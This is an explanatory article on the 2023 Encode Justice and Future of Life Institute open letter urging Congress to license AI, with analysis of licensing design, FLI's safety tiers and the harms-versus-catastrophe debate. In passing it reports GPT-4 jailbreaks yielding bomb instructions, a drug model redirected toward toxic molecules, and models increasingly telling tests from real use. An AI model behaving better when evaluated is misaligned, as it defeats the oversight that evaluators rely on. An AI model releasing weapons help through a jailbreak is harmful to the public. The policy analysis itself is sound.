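# "AI Licensing for a Better Future": the 2023 open letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute

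## What the letter says and who wrote it

*AI Licensing for a Better Future* is an open letter to the US Congress about regulating artificial intelligence (AI), published on 25 October 2023 by two advocacy organisations, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). They asked for a federal licensing regime, under which an AI developer would need a public authority's permission before a specified step, such as releasing a model. They argued that one such regime could both reduce the harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and disinformation, and lower the chance of a catastrophe. Senate leaders were then working towards a first comprehensive law on AI and had not settled its contents.

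The letter went to eight legislators. Encode Justice and FLI gave no reason for the choice, but the offices these people held explain it well enough. Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, was the Senate majority leader. In June 2023 he had announced a plan for AI legislation and promised a series of private meetings with experts, the AI Insight Forums. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, lists his three co-hosts: the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. All three were addressees. The other four sat in the House of Representatives: Anna Eshoo, Michael McCaul, Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte, whom Barnabi (2023), in *AI Caucus introduces legislation to 'spur groundbreaking scientific research'*, identifies as the co-chairs and vice-chairs of the congressional AI caucus. (A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest. It has no formal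 power over bills.)

The seven addressees other than Schumer had all backed the CREATE AI Act, a July 2023 bill. According to the Office of Senator Cory Booker's *Booker, Heinrich, Young, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Expand Access* (2023), it would give researchers and students shared computing power, data and facilities for testing AI. The bill was meant to let more people work on AI and did not restrict anyone's releases. The licensing idea came from an outline published in September by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, neither of whom was an addressee.

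### Licences, registration and audits

Licensing, registration and auditing give a government quite different powers, though people often confuse them. Under a licensing regime, a developer needs the authority's approval before taking a given step. Registration only requires the developer to tell the authority that something exists, such as a very large stock of computing power, and the developer can then carry on. In an audit, someone examines a system and reports on it. A bad report may embarrass the company, but the system stays in use unless another rule sets a consequence for the finding.

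A month before the joint letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for three measures in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). It wanted large accumulations of computing resources to be registered, powerful systems to be audited for risks and biases, and developers to need a licence to deploy those systems, which they would get only by proving them safe, secure and ethical. A government can combine these measures, for instance by making a satisfactory audit a condition of the licence.

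The distinction between general-purpose and narrow AI matters for the letter's scope. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including some its developer did not specifically design it for. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. Narrow AI does one job, such as screening job applications, or works in one field. A licensing regime is "tiered" when its requirements grow stricter as a system's capability or risk increases.

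### The text

Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute begin the letter with present harms of AI: algorithmic bias (software that treats some groups of people worse than others), disinformation, the erosion of democracy and the displacement of workers. They give no examples or figures for these, presumably because they did not expect anyone to dispute them.

The letter gives three examples of the larger risks. It says early reports indicated that users could "jailbreak" GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, and get bomb-making instructions from it. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model answers something its developer trained it to refuse. The letter also says that people could repurpose AI for drug discovery to design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. It does not discuss the further work needed to make a weapon after designing it on a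 computer. Finally, it says that if AI comes to surpass humans at most tasks, humans may struggle to control it, possibly with "existential" consequences, meaning consequences for humanity's survival.

Drug-discovery tools are narrow AI, so the drug-discovery example fits a little awkwardly with the common view that narrow AI causes the present harms and general-purpose AI poses the catastrophic risks. If the example is sound, licensing only general-purpose models would miss a catastrophic risk, which may be one reason the two organisations asked for licensing to cover both kinds.

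The letter's subtitle, *On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats*, comes from its next argument. The two groups write that AI governance is "not zero-sum", because effective regulation now can limit present harms and also mitigate the worst future ones. Legislators should therefore reject the "false choice" between them. The groups had a real dispute in mind. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes it as one between people most concerned about AI's existing social effects and people most concerned about its possible future dangers. The letter asserts the claim without support at this point, so any support has to come from the proposed licence.

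The letter describes the licence in a single paragraph. Encode Justice and FLI want it to cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. They want evaluators independent of the developer to run tests that deliberately cover both sets of worries: bias, discrimination and behavioural manipulation, as well as loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. They want the authority to block deployment of an advanced system until its developer has shown that the system is "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its potential benefits outweigh its dangers.

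The letter makes three further recommendations. One is a federal oversight body to run the licensing, similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety. The new body should be able to regulate systems before and after deployment and adapt its rules as the technology changes.

Encode Justice and FLI also want the United States to lead in setting international standards, with binding agreements as the eventual aim. They consider the UK, the EU and China necessary parties, along with countries that don't build advanced AI but still bear its risks, many of them in the Global South.

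The last recommendation is that civil society, academics and the public should have a central part in making AI policy, and that industry should not dominate. This was a pointed recommendation to make to Schumer and his co-hosts because, by Miller's count, around sixty percent of the guests at the first Insight Forum, six weeks earlier, were public figures from well-known technology companies.

The letter has one central proposal, the licence, and three additions to it, but FLI's web page describes the letter as a call for "three concrete US policies". FLI's newsletter *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety* follows the letter's structure, presenting the licensing regime first and then listing three things that the partners "also jointly recommend". If the web page means those three, it leaves out the main proposal. The additions also differ in kind. The oversight body exists to administer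 the licence, so Congress could hardly adopt it alone, while the call for wider participation is about how to make policy and would apply to any AI bill.

### Who signed

Two organisations, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, signed the letter. No individuals signed it, and the organisations did not open it for public signatures.

FLI's best-known publication is another open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. FLI's website shows 31,810 names, while its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) gives the total as "over 33,000".

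In March, FLI used the pause letter to ask companies to hold back voluntarily from training. In October, it joined Encode Justice in asking legislators for a binding law, and they singled out deployment instead. A long list of names helps show companies and the press that alarm is widespread, but it is less obviously useful to a congressional office weighing a regulatory design. Because the October letter had no such list, it is not evidence of how many experts, or how many of the pause letter's signatories, wanted licensing.

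### Encode Justice

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in California in 2020, when she was 15. According to The Hindu, she did so to oppose Proposition 25, a state ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate the risk a defendant poses. The measure failed. The group then campaigned against facial recognition in schools, and in May 2023 Revanur led ten youth organisations in asking Congress and the White House to put more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards. *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI*, an issue of Politico's DFD newsletter, covered that request. The licensing letter's passage on participation continues the same demand.

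In the letter, Encode Justice describes itself as a movement of nearly 900 young people worldwide. The profile *Encode Justice*, from the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, gives a figure of over 600 members for the same month. Most members were unpaid school and college students, and Revanur has since said how hard it was to turn their energy into political results. The organisation is now called Encode and has become a small professional lobbying group.

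Its views changed as well. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and produces a podcast, Revanur said that in 2020 she had doubted AI's capabilities. She feared that people would overrate it and defer to biased or unreliable systems in courts and elsewhere because that was efficient. Friends tried to persuade her to worry about more powerful AI but did not succeed. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year at college, and using language models every day left her "humbled" by how dismissive she had been. She now thinks society greatly underestimates what AI will be able to do.

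This is a recollection given years later by someone whose organisation has since made catastrophic risk a main concern, so it may make the change of mind sound neater than it was. The dates are consistent with it, though. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and eleven months later Encode Justice signed a letter that mentions "the specter of catastrophic AI" but rules out abandoning its "unfinished efforts" on existing harms.

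### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded FLI in 2014, including the physicist Max Tegmark, its president, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its stated aim is to make powerful new technologies serve life and to prevent "extreme large-scale risks", and it has worked on nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons as well as AI. It lobbies, makes films, and gives grants. FLI reports that its 2023 grants included $1.4 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

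FLI had already made the core licensing demand in its September recommendations, which call for a deployment licence that depends on proof from the developer, in wording close to the joint letter's. The recommendations also mention auditing for biases, so Encode Justice was not the only partner concerned with harms other than catastrophes. The partnership did add a co-signatory with a record of work on discrimination, at a time when critics of the pause letter were accusing its supporters of neglecting that issue.

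The two groups worked together on more than the letter. In its annual report for 2023, FLI lists Encode Justice among the partners it helped to place articles and secure interviews. The report covers the whole year, so that help may have come before or after the letter. Revanur has also been a guest on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, where topics included the "illusory divide" between AI ethics and AI safety.

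Encode now lists FLI among its funders, and when that funding began bears on how independent the two signatures were. The earliest grant on record is $250,000 for general support. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025), the web page for that grant, is dated 1 February 2025, and FLI counts the money among its 2024 grants, so both dates fall after the letter. Encode does not appear in the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants*, and InfluenceWatch's list of Encode Justice's funders, compiled in October 2023, does not include FLI. This suggests that the funding began in 2024, but FLI's yearly lists show only some of its grants, so an earlier grant cannot be ruled out.

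### October 2023

Encode Justice and FLI published in the middle of an unusually busy few weeks for AI policy:

- **13 September:** Schumer held the first Insight Forum behind closed doors. More than 65 senators came to hear guests who included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI.
- **24 October:** The second forum took up innovation. Tegmark was one of 21 guests, and argued that innovation and safety could coexist only with government oversight, a case he also set out in a written statement.
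- **25 October:** The joint letter appeared.
- **30 October:** President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI. The next day, Axios (2023) reported, Schumer and his three co-hosts went to the White House to meet him.
- **1 November:** Schumer held two more forums, on the workforce and on "high impact" uses of AI. The UK's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park the same day, with 28 countries present, China among them, and Tegmark in attendance.

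Schumer also spoke about AI on the Senate floor on the day the letter came out. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, he reports a consensus among the forum's guests that government "has to be involved", and says he will encourage committees to start drafting bipartisan bills. He lists job loss and racial and gender bias among the harms to minimise, and says that only government can provide the guardrails, but he does not mention licences. The only figure in the speech, though, is the $32 billion that almost everyone in the room had called a floor for federal investment in AI.

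## How the proposed licence would work

The letter proposes requiring licences for general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, and for high-risk uses of narrow AI, such as an employer's use of a program to sort job applications. Encode Justice and FLI want the regime to be "precisely scoped", but they leave Congress to set the scope. They don't define "high-risk" or say how many tiers there should be or what would move a system from one tier to the next.

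### The release test

Under the letter's proposal, a developer could release a system only after proving that it has qualities such as fairness and safety and that it promises more good than harm. This burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. If evaluators could not tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could not release it, whereas it could if the regulator had to prove danger. Tests of AI systems often give unclear results, so the burden of proof might decide more cases than the wording of the standard.

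The two halves of the test don't fit together in an obvious way, because once a developer has shown that a system is safe, few risks should remain for the benefits to outweigh. The test makes more sense if "safe" means something like "safe enough" and the benefits are weighed against the remaining risks. That comparison is still hard, because a chatbot may help its users and harm people who have never used it, whereas a patient who takes a drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects. The letter gives no method for weighing benefits to some people against harms to others.

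The letter does not say who would choose or pay the independent evaluators. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) borrows a definition from financial auditing, under which an auditor is independent if the company pays it only the audit fee. The paper also mentions a stricter version, in which the auditor takes no money from the company, as with public inspections.

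### What the letter adds to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Encode Justice and FLI call their regime "similar to" the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, and the two closely match in scope. The senators' one-page outline, available from Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

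The letter and the senators' outline set quite different conditions for getting a licence. Under the outline, a company would register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (rules for handling the data it uses) and reporting of adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit the applicant. The senators do not state what test result would stop a release, so a company with an exemplary testing programme and a worrying model might still qualify. Their conditions concern how a company works, whereas the letter's test concerns the system itself. The letter also adds the burden of proof, the comparison of benefits with risks, and the tiers, since the senators list the same conditions for GPT-4 and for facial recognition.

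The outline also contains several proposals that the letter omits. The senators want people to be able to sue AI companies for harm, and want Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what others post, does not cover AI. They suggest giving state attorneys general enforcement powers, and call for a public database of models and incidents and conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff. The letter names labour displacement as a present harm but does not list it among the things evaluators should assess, whereas the outline's oversight body would at least monitor AI's effects on employment. Encode Justice and FLI may have assumed all this was included when they endorsed a similar regime.

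### How FLI filled the gaps

FLI produced two fuller versions of the idea within days of the letter. Encode Justice signed neither, so they are evidence only of what FLI had in mind.

On 24 October 2023, FLI's president proposed that auditors check a developer's safety and security protocols before training starts, then assess the finished system before release (Tegmark, 2023, *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*). The letter's release test covers only deployment, so it would not prevent someone from stealing a dangerous model before its developer applied to release it.

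Tegmark also wanted licences to limit the publication of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take them back. After release, monitoring and reporting would continue for the system's lifetime, much as drug companies must track side effects. He would refuse any licence to develop "uncontrollable" AI, meaning systems far beyond humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. That refusal would last until people could be "absolutely certain" that sufficient safeguards were in place, a standard no developer could ever meet if it is taken literally.

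Five days after the letter, FLI's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) set numerical thresholds for the tiers. The web version, *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023), lists FLI as the only author. The policy has four AI Safety Levels (ASL), the first three based on a voluntary scheme of the AI company Anthropic. A system reaches a level through either its capabilities or the amount of computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

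| Level | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None | No meaningful catastrophic risk, as with a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | None | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as bioweapon instructions that are not yet useful | Developer registers with its national authority | National authorities audit the system's safety |
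| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse than from search engines or textbooks, or low-level autonomy | National authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set limit |
| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Potential to enable AI that matches human experts at all economically valuable cognitive tasks | International agency approves a safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof that the model meets its specifications, including controllability and alignment with human values |

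Until the international agency existed, the UN Security Council would have to approve ASL-4 systems. Tegmark conceded in his statement that researchers could not yet reliably understand or predict the most advanced models of the day, let alone more powerful ones. A rule requiring formal proof would therefore have effectively banned systems at the top level.

In a scorecard in the same document, FLI compared 17 texts, from legislation to manifestos, and found that seven put the burden of proof on the developer. These include FLI's own policy and two versions of the EU's AI Act, but not President Biden's executive order. FLI did not score the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

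### Three systems under FLI's policy

Consider how the levels would apply to three systems.

- **A small tool that screens CVs.** It poses no catastrophic risk and takes little computation to train, so it appears to belong in ASL-1. Its developer would face no requirements before training or release. FLI's liability rule would not apply either, because it starts above ASL-1.
- **A chatbot trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP that shows early dangerous capabilities.** Its training used less than a third of the computation that triggers ASL-3, but its capabilities put it in ASL-2. The developer would have to register the training plans, report incidents and submit to audits.
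- **A model trained with 2×10²⁶ FLOP.** This is twice the ASL-3 trigger, so the model is in ASL-3 even if testers find nothing dangerous in it. The developer would need approval of its safety plan before training, and approval of its risk assessment before release.

The chatbot's developer should have registered before training, but ASL-2 has no compute trigger. The developer would have to predict the capabilities that put the chatbot in ASL-2, because they appear only once training is under way. The large model avoids this problem because a company knows roughly how much computation it is about to buy. But a compute trigger goes out of date. Guha and colleagues point out that smaller models keep matching the performance of larger ones, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more of the systems that matter. FLI partly anticipated this by adding the capability triggers and letting the international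 agency lower the thresholds.

The result for the CV tool is the hardest to reconcile with the letter. Hiring software can discriminate against thousands of people, so it is a natural candidate for the "high-risk" uses of narrow AI that the letter proposes to license. But FLI's levels rank systems by their potential for catastrophe, which puts the tool at the same level as the chess program. Adding levels or moving the thresholds would not fix this. A regime as broad as the letter's would need a separate way to bring systems under licensing based on what people use them for, with its own requirements.

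FLI might reply that it never intended the policy for this purpose. It describes the framework as "by no means exhaustive", and Tegmark thought that existing regulators could often handle narrow AI in fields such as employment with minor changes to their rules, though he also wanted licences for narrow AI in high-risk applications such as critical infrastructure. This division of labour is sensible, but it is harder to reconcile with the letter, in which one federal body administers the whole licensing regime.

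### The comparison with car safety

Encode Justice and FLI modelled that body on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an odd choice because NHTSA does not license cars. The law requires manufacturers to certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards (NHTSA, 2020). Decades earlier, in a reply to a company asking about the lamps on its recovery trucks, NHTSA wrote that it "does not 'approve' vehicles or equipment". The agency sets the standards and, according to its *OVSC Mission*, tests vehicles at random for compliance. It also investigates defects and can order a recall, after which the manufacturer must provide a repair, replacement or refund without charge, according to a summary of the law on the reference site PolicyRisk.

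A company cannot market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has studied the trial results and approved it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation": the regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They list the joint letter among proposals for FDA-style licensing, although the letter never mentions the FDA. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a similar system at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves the design of an aircraft and separately approves the manufacture of copies.

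If Congress had copied NHTSA's system, AI developers would have certified their own models and released them, and the agency would have had to find a fault before stepping in. That nearly reverses the letter's burden of proof. The comparison works better for the letter's request for regulation after deployment, and perhaps the two groups only wanted a familiar example of a federal safety agency. Tegmark had used the FDA and the FAA as examples the day before, and FLI modelled the approvals in its own policy on the FDA's.

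### Turning "fair" and "dangerous" into tests

The licensing agency would need tests with pass marks, whichever existing agency Congress modelled it on. In response to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that licensing first requires definitions of safety, responsibility and harm. Guha and colleagues doubt that a regulator can define these terms for every purpose at once.

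Fairness is hard to audit because reasonable definitions of it can conflict. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 from group A and 30 from group B are qualified. A perfectly accurate CV-screening tool would pass 50 and 30. It would treat all qualified applicants alike, but group B's pass rate would be only 60 percent of group A's. To equalise the rates, the tool would have to reject qualified people or pass unqualified ones. Guha and colleagues warn that auditors will interpret a duty not to discriminate in different ways if it names no measure, while a rule that specifies one measure may miss other kinds of bias or even make them worse.

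New York City ran into this problem when it required bias audits of hiring software. The city twice delayed enforcement after receiving many comments and requests for clarification. Its final rule, in April 2023, used an "impact ratio", which compares the rates at which candidates pass the screening, by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. People still disagreed about the details, but an auditor can calculate the ratio. This suggests that a regulator can make "fair" testable for one known use if it is willing to choose a definition and defend it.

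Nobody knows in advance how a general-purpose model will be used. Car crash tests imitate common accidents, but Guha and colleagues ask what the equivalent would be for a model not built for a particular task. Calling a model dangerous also requires a point of comparison. They found that Wikipedia gave pointers substantially similar to the ones that caused alarm when chatbots gave them to students asking about pandemic viruses. That comparison involved early chatbots, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. How much a model adds to what people can already find is still the right question, and FLI's policy addresses it with an ASL-3 trigger that compares a system with search engines and textbooks.

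Guha and colleagues also object to a single AI regulator, since agencies with relevant expertise already oversee many high-risk uses. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995. The researchers' policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Stanford HAI, 2023), warns of "redundant, ambiguous, or conflicting jurisdiction". Tegmark's division of responsibilities would address much of this objection, because a central authority would regulate general-purpose AI and advise the agencies that handle narrow AI. The FDA's approvals also show that the government can license AI when it knows what the system is for. The brief recommends starting with incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, so that officials learn about the risks before they write detailed rules.

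### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell identify a stable product as one condition that makes approval work for drugs. A drug is the same molecule after approval as before, but companies and users keep changing AI models by training them further or connecting them to other software, and any such change can alter the risk. This raises the question of when an altered model needs a new licence. For medical devices, the FDA has begun to explore letting developers describe limited future updates in advance, so that the first approval covers them. Guha and colleagues think this may suit narrow devices better than frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

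Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades, and trials with many patients yield usable probabilities. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but they tend to look for what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use. FLI's ASL-3 requirement therefore looks optimistic, since a developer would have to put a numerical limit on the probability of events that have never happened.

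Carpenter and Ezell still think parts of the drug model are worth having. Firms test more because the regulator can refuse approval, and they have reason to behave well because they will need approval for their next product too. The FDA acquired its power over drugs in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. Registration, incident reports and better tests could similarly prepare the way for AI licensing. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual regulation relies on learning from accidents, and that the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from.

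### Limits in US law

Mark and Scher examine whether such a licence would survive in court. They work at organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and they favour approval regulation despite their warnings about it. Their first conclusion supports the letter: no existing agency has the power to license AI models in general, and the Supreme Court now expects Congress to grant such important powers explicitly. The president therefore could not create the regime alone without legal risk.

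Free speech is a more awkward problem. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms and the text that people produce with language models, but probably not model weights. If a court found that the licence restricted protected speech, it could treat it as a "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking. Courts accept such licensing only with safeguards, including clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review. The letter's term "ethical" is not a clear standard. The government must also bear the burden of justifying a refusal, whereas the letter puts the burden on the developer.

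Courts do not require the safeguards if a rule is neutral about the content of speech, and Mark and Scher argue that tests for dangerous conduct could qualify as neutral. Tests for bias or manipulation would probably be harder to defend as neutral, because they more directly assess what a model says. Congress could also divide the burden, so that a developer must supply evidence of safety to get a decision and the agency must defend any refusal in court.

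The remaining difficulty is how long it takes to make a rule. For a major new rule, White House review can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and a second review can take 90 more. Together these steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer the comments. Approval to collect information from companies can add more than 200 days. Mark and Scher therefore recommend that Congress exempt AI licensing from White House review and public comment. This would give Encode Justice and FLI the agile regulator they asked for, but it would also remove the public's main formal opportunity to influence the rules, even though they had asked for the public to have a central part in making AI policy.

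## Can one licence address both present harms and catastrophic risks?

Encode Justice and FLI offered the licence as their way out of the "false choice" between present harms and possible catastrophes. Their argument depends on five premises:

1. AI is already doing real harm.
2. Catastrophic risks are serious enough to justify action now.
3. Work on one of these problems need not come at the expense of the other.
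4. A licence would help with both.
5. Licensing is feasible and would not cost more than it gains.

The two groups state the first four, at least briefly, but say nothing about costs or enforcement. Without the fifth, the argument would show that Congress should act on both problems but leave open whether it should use a licence.

### The evidence for both kinds of harm

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that AI already causes harm. On 17 October 2023, eight days before the letter, more than 80 human rights and civil rights organisations gave Congress many examples in a statement that appears in Human Rights Watch's *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights* (2023). The organisations describe hiring software that creates barriers for disabled people, women, older people and people of colour. They also report that police have arrested and jailed people, most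 of them Black, because of false facial recognition matches.

The evidence is weaker for some of the other harms in the letter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published before December 2025 for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that governments set up after the Bletchley summit. They found that people use AI to manipulate others, but not yet widely. Early data showed no effect on overall employment, but there were signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few occupations, such as writing. Encode Justice and FLI had strong grounds for listing bias as a current harm in 2023, but they were partly making a prediction when they included "labor displacement".

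Their two examples of dangerous capabilities are also weaker evidence than they seem. The reports about GPT-4 and bomb-making showed that OpenAI's safeguards could fail, but not that the model made a large attack more likely, since such instructions were in circulation long before chatbots. Bengio's group later found that safeguards had improved, but that users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it up.

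The drug-discovery example comes from an experiment in which researchers redirected a drug-design model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, points out that nobody synthesised or tested any of them. The researchers showed how easily someone can turn a medical tool to a harmful purpose, but not that the new molecules were toxic or that anyone could produce and use them. The letter's phrase "lethal chemical weapons" is too strong for a list of computer predictions.

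Later evidence supports the case better than either example does. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also describe trials that compared people using AI with people who had only the internet. In the earlier trials AI gave little or no advantage, but in a recent one it helped substantially on harmless stand-in tasks. Experts still disagree about how much this matters in practice, because an attacker also needs equipment, controlled materials and hands-on skill.

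The same group judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. That judgement doesn't cover the stronger models released since. The group also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes the risk more worrying but also makes a licence that depends on tests less reliable.

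Critics object that catastrophic risks are too speculative to act on. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Bengio's group describes the difficulty more even-handedly as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt useless rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. The evidence seems good enough to justify compulsory testing and reporting, because a government has reason to want to know when a company cannot rule out that its product would help someone make a weapon. Whether the evidence also justifies keeping a model off the market depends on how much harm refusing a licence would do.

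### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

The rights groups asked Congress to "center" the current impacts of AI in its forums, hearings and bills. In their statement, they did not mention catastrophe or accuse anyone of distracting Congress, although the line "The risks posed by AI are not theoretical" hints at a contrast. An organisation could have signed both the statement and the joint letter without contradicting itself. Still, the groups were asking Congress to give current impacts priority, which it can't give to every issue.

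Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In the institute's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she calls the focus on future harms a common rhetorical sleight of hand among industry figures, who "position accountability right out into the future". She was talking about companies, not campaign groups such as Encode Justice and FLI. But *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that critics think academics and civil society groups can also serve corporate interests unintentionally when they talk about existential risk, partly because such talk makes the technology sound powerful and attracts investment.

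Sinha made the same complaint in September 2026, writing in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" that month's discussion of AI. By Sinha's count, this has happened about once a year since FLI's pause letter.

Researchers can test part of this claim by checking whether people who hear about catastrophe stop worrying about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risk. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely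 these were and how much they would matter.

Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they still rated as more likely than catastrophe. The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction, as people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the effect. Its estimate was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

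This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, though years of news coverage might affect people differently from a few headlines read in one sitting. It tells us much less about Congress, because a committee with time for one more hearing has to choose a subject, while a survey participant can rate both risks highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

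Institutions have a mixed record of addressing present harms and catastrophic risks together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities, so alarm about catastrophe had not displaced those subjects. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The narrower report was meant to complement other work on the broader concerns, including that of a new United Nations panel. That division of labour is reasonable if the other bodies do their part, but present harms did lose their place in a prominent document.

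In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) defend the "not zero-sum" claim more fully than the letter does. They argue that present harms and catastrophic risks each strengthen the case for regulating the other. Fear of catastrophe can persuade legislators who care little about discrimination or privacy to support regulation, and Congress can amend a law aimed at present harms when more powerful systems arrive. They also warn that meaningful regulation is unlikely if its supporters cannot agree on why AI is dangerous.

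The two groups offer reasoning here but no data. Their argument is most convincing about getting a bill onto the agenda. Once staff start drafting, they have to decide which tests to require and which agency gets the money, and allies who agreed that AI was dangerous may find that they wanted different laws. However, the argument doesn't require Congress to have unlimited attention, because Congress could spend its limited time on a single law if that law dealt with both present harms and catastrophic risks. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether a licence can do both.

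### A safe model that discriminates

Some of a licensing authority's work would address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red-teaming, in which testers can look for toxic outputs and dangerous information in the same exercise. An authority would also need only one legal right of access to a model and one system for reporting incidents. But sharing these tools would not settle what the authority should decide when a model passes one kind of test and fails the other.

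Suppose a company applies to release a general-purpose model. The evaluators find that it gives no useful help with weapons and shows no sign of escaping human control. They then give it pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and it consistently ranks the ones with women's names lower. Should the authority refuse the licence?

Under the letter's wording, the authority should refuse a licence to a general-purpose model that is unfair in hiring, because fairness is a separate condition and large benefits elsewhere could not make up for failing it. But refusal would deny the model to programmers and translators who would never use it to hire anyone. If the authority granted the licence anyway, the fairness requirement would mean little for general-purpose models.

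The authority could instead license the model on condition that nobody uses it to screen applicants until it passes a test designed for hiring. This fits the harm better, because the model only discriminates against applicants if an employer uses it on them, and the employer is easy to identify and already subject to discrimination law. But it makes sense to block the release itself if a model could help someone build a weapon, because any one of millions of users might misuse it, and a condition of use would not deter a person planning mass murder.

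Such a condition is harder to enforce once the developer publishes the model's weights, although the law on employers would still apply.

One agency could handle both problems, but it would have to make two decisions, one about releasing a model and another about using it in a sensitive field. FLI's tiers leave out the decision about use. If the decisions were separate, the agency would not have to weigh discrimination against the chance of a pandemic on a single scale. It would still have to divide its staff and budget between the two decisions, so some of the competition for attention would move from Congress to the agency.

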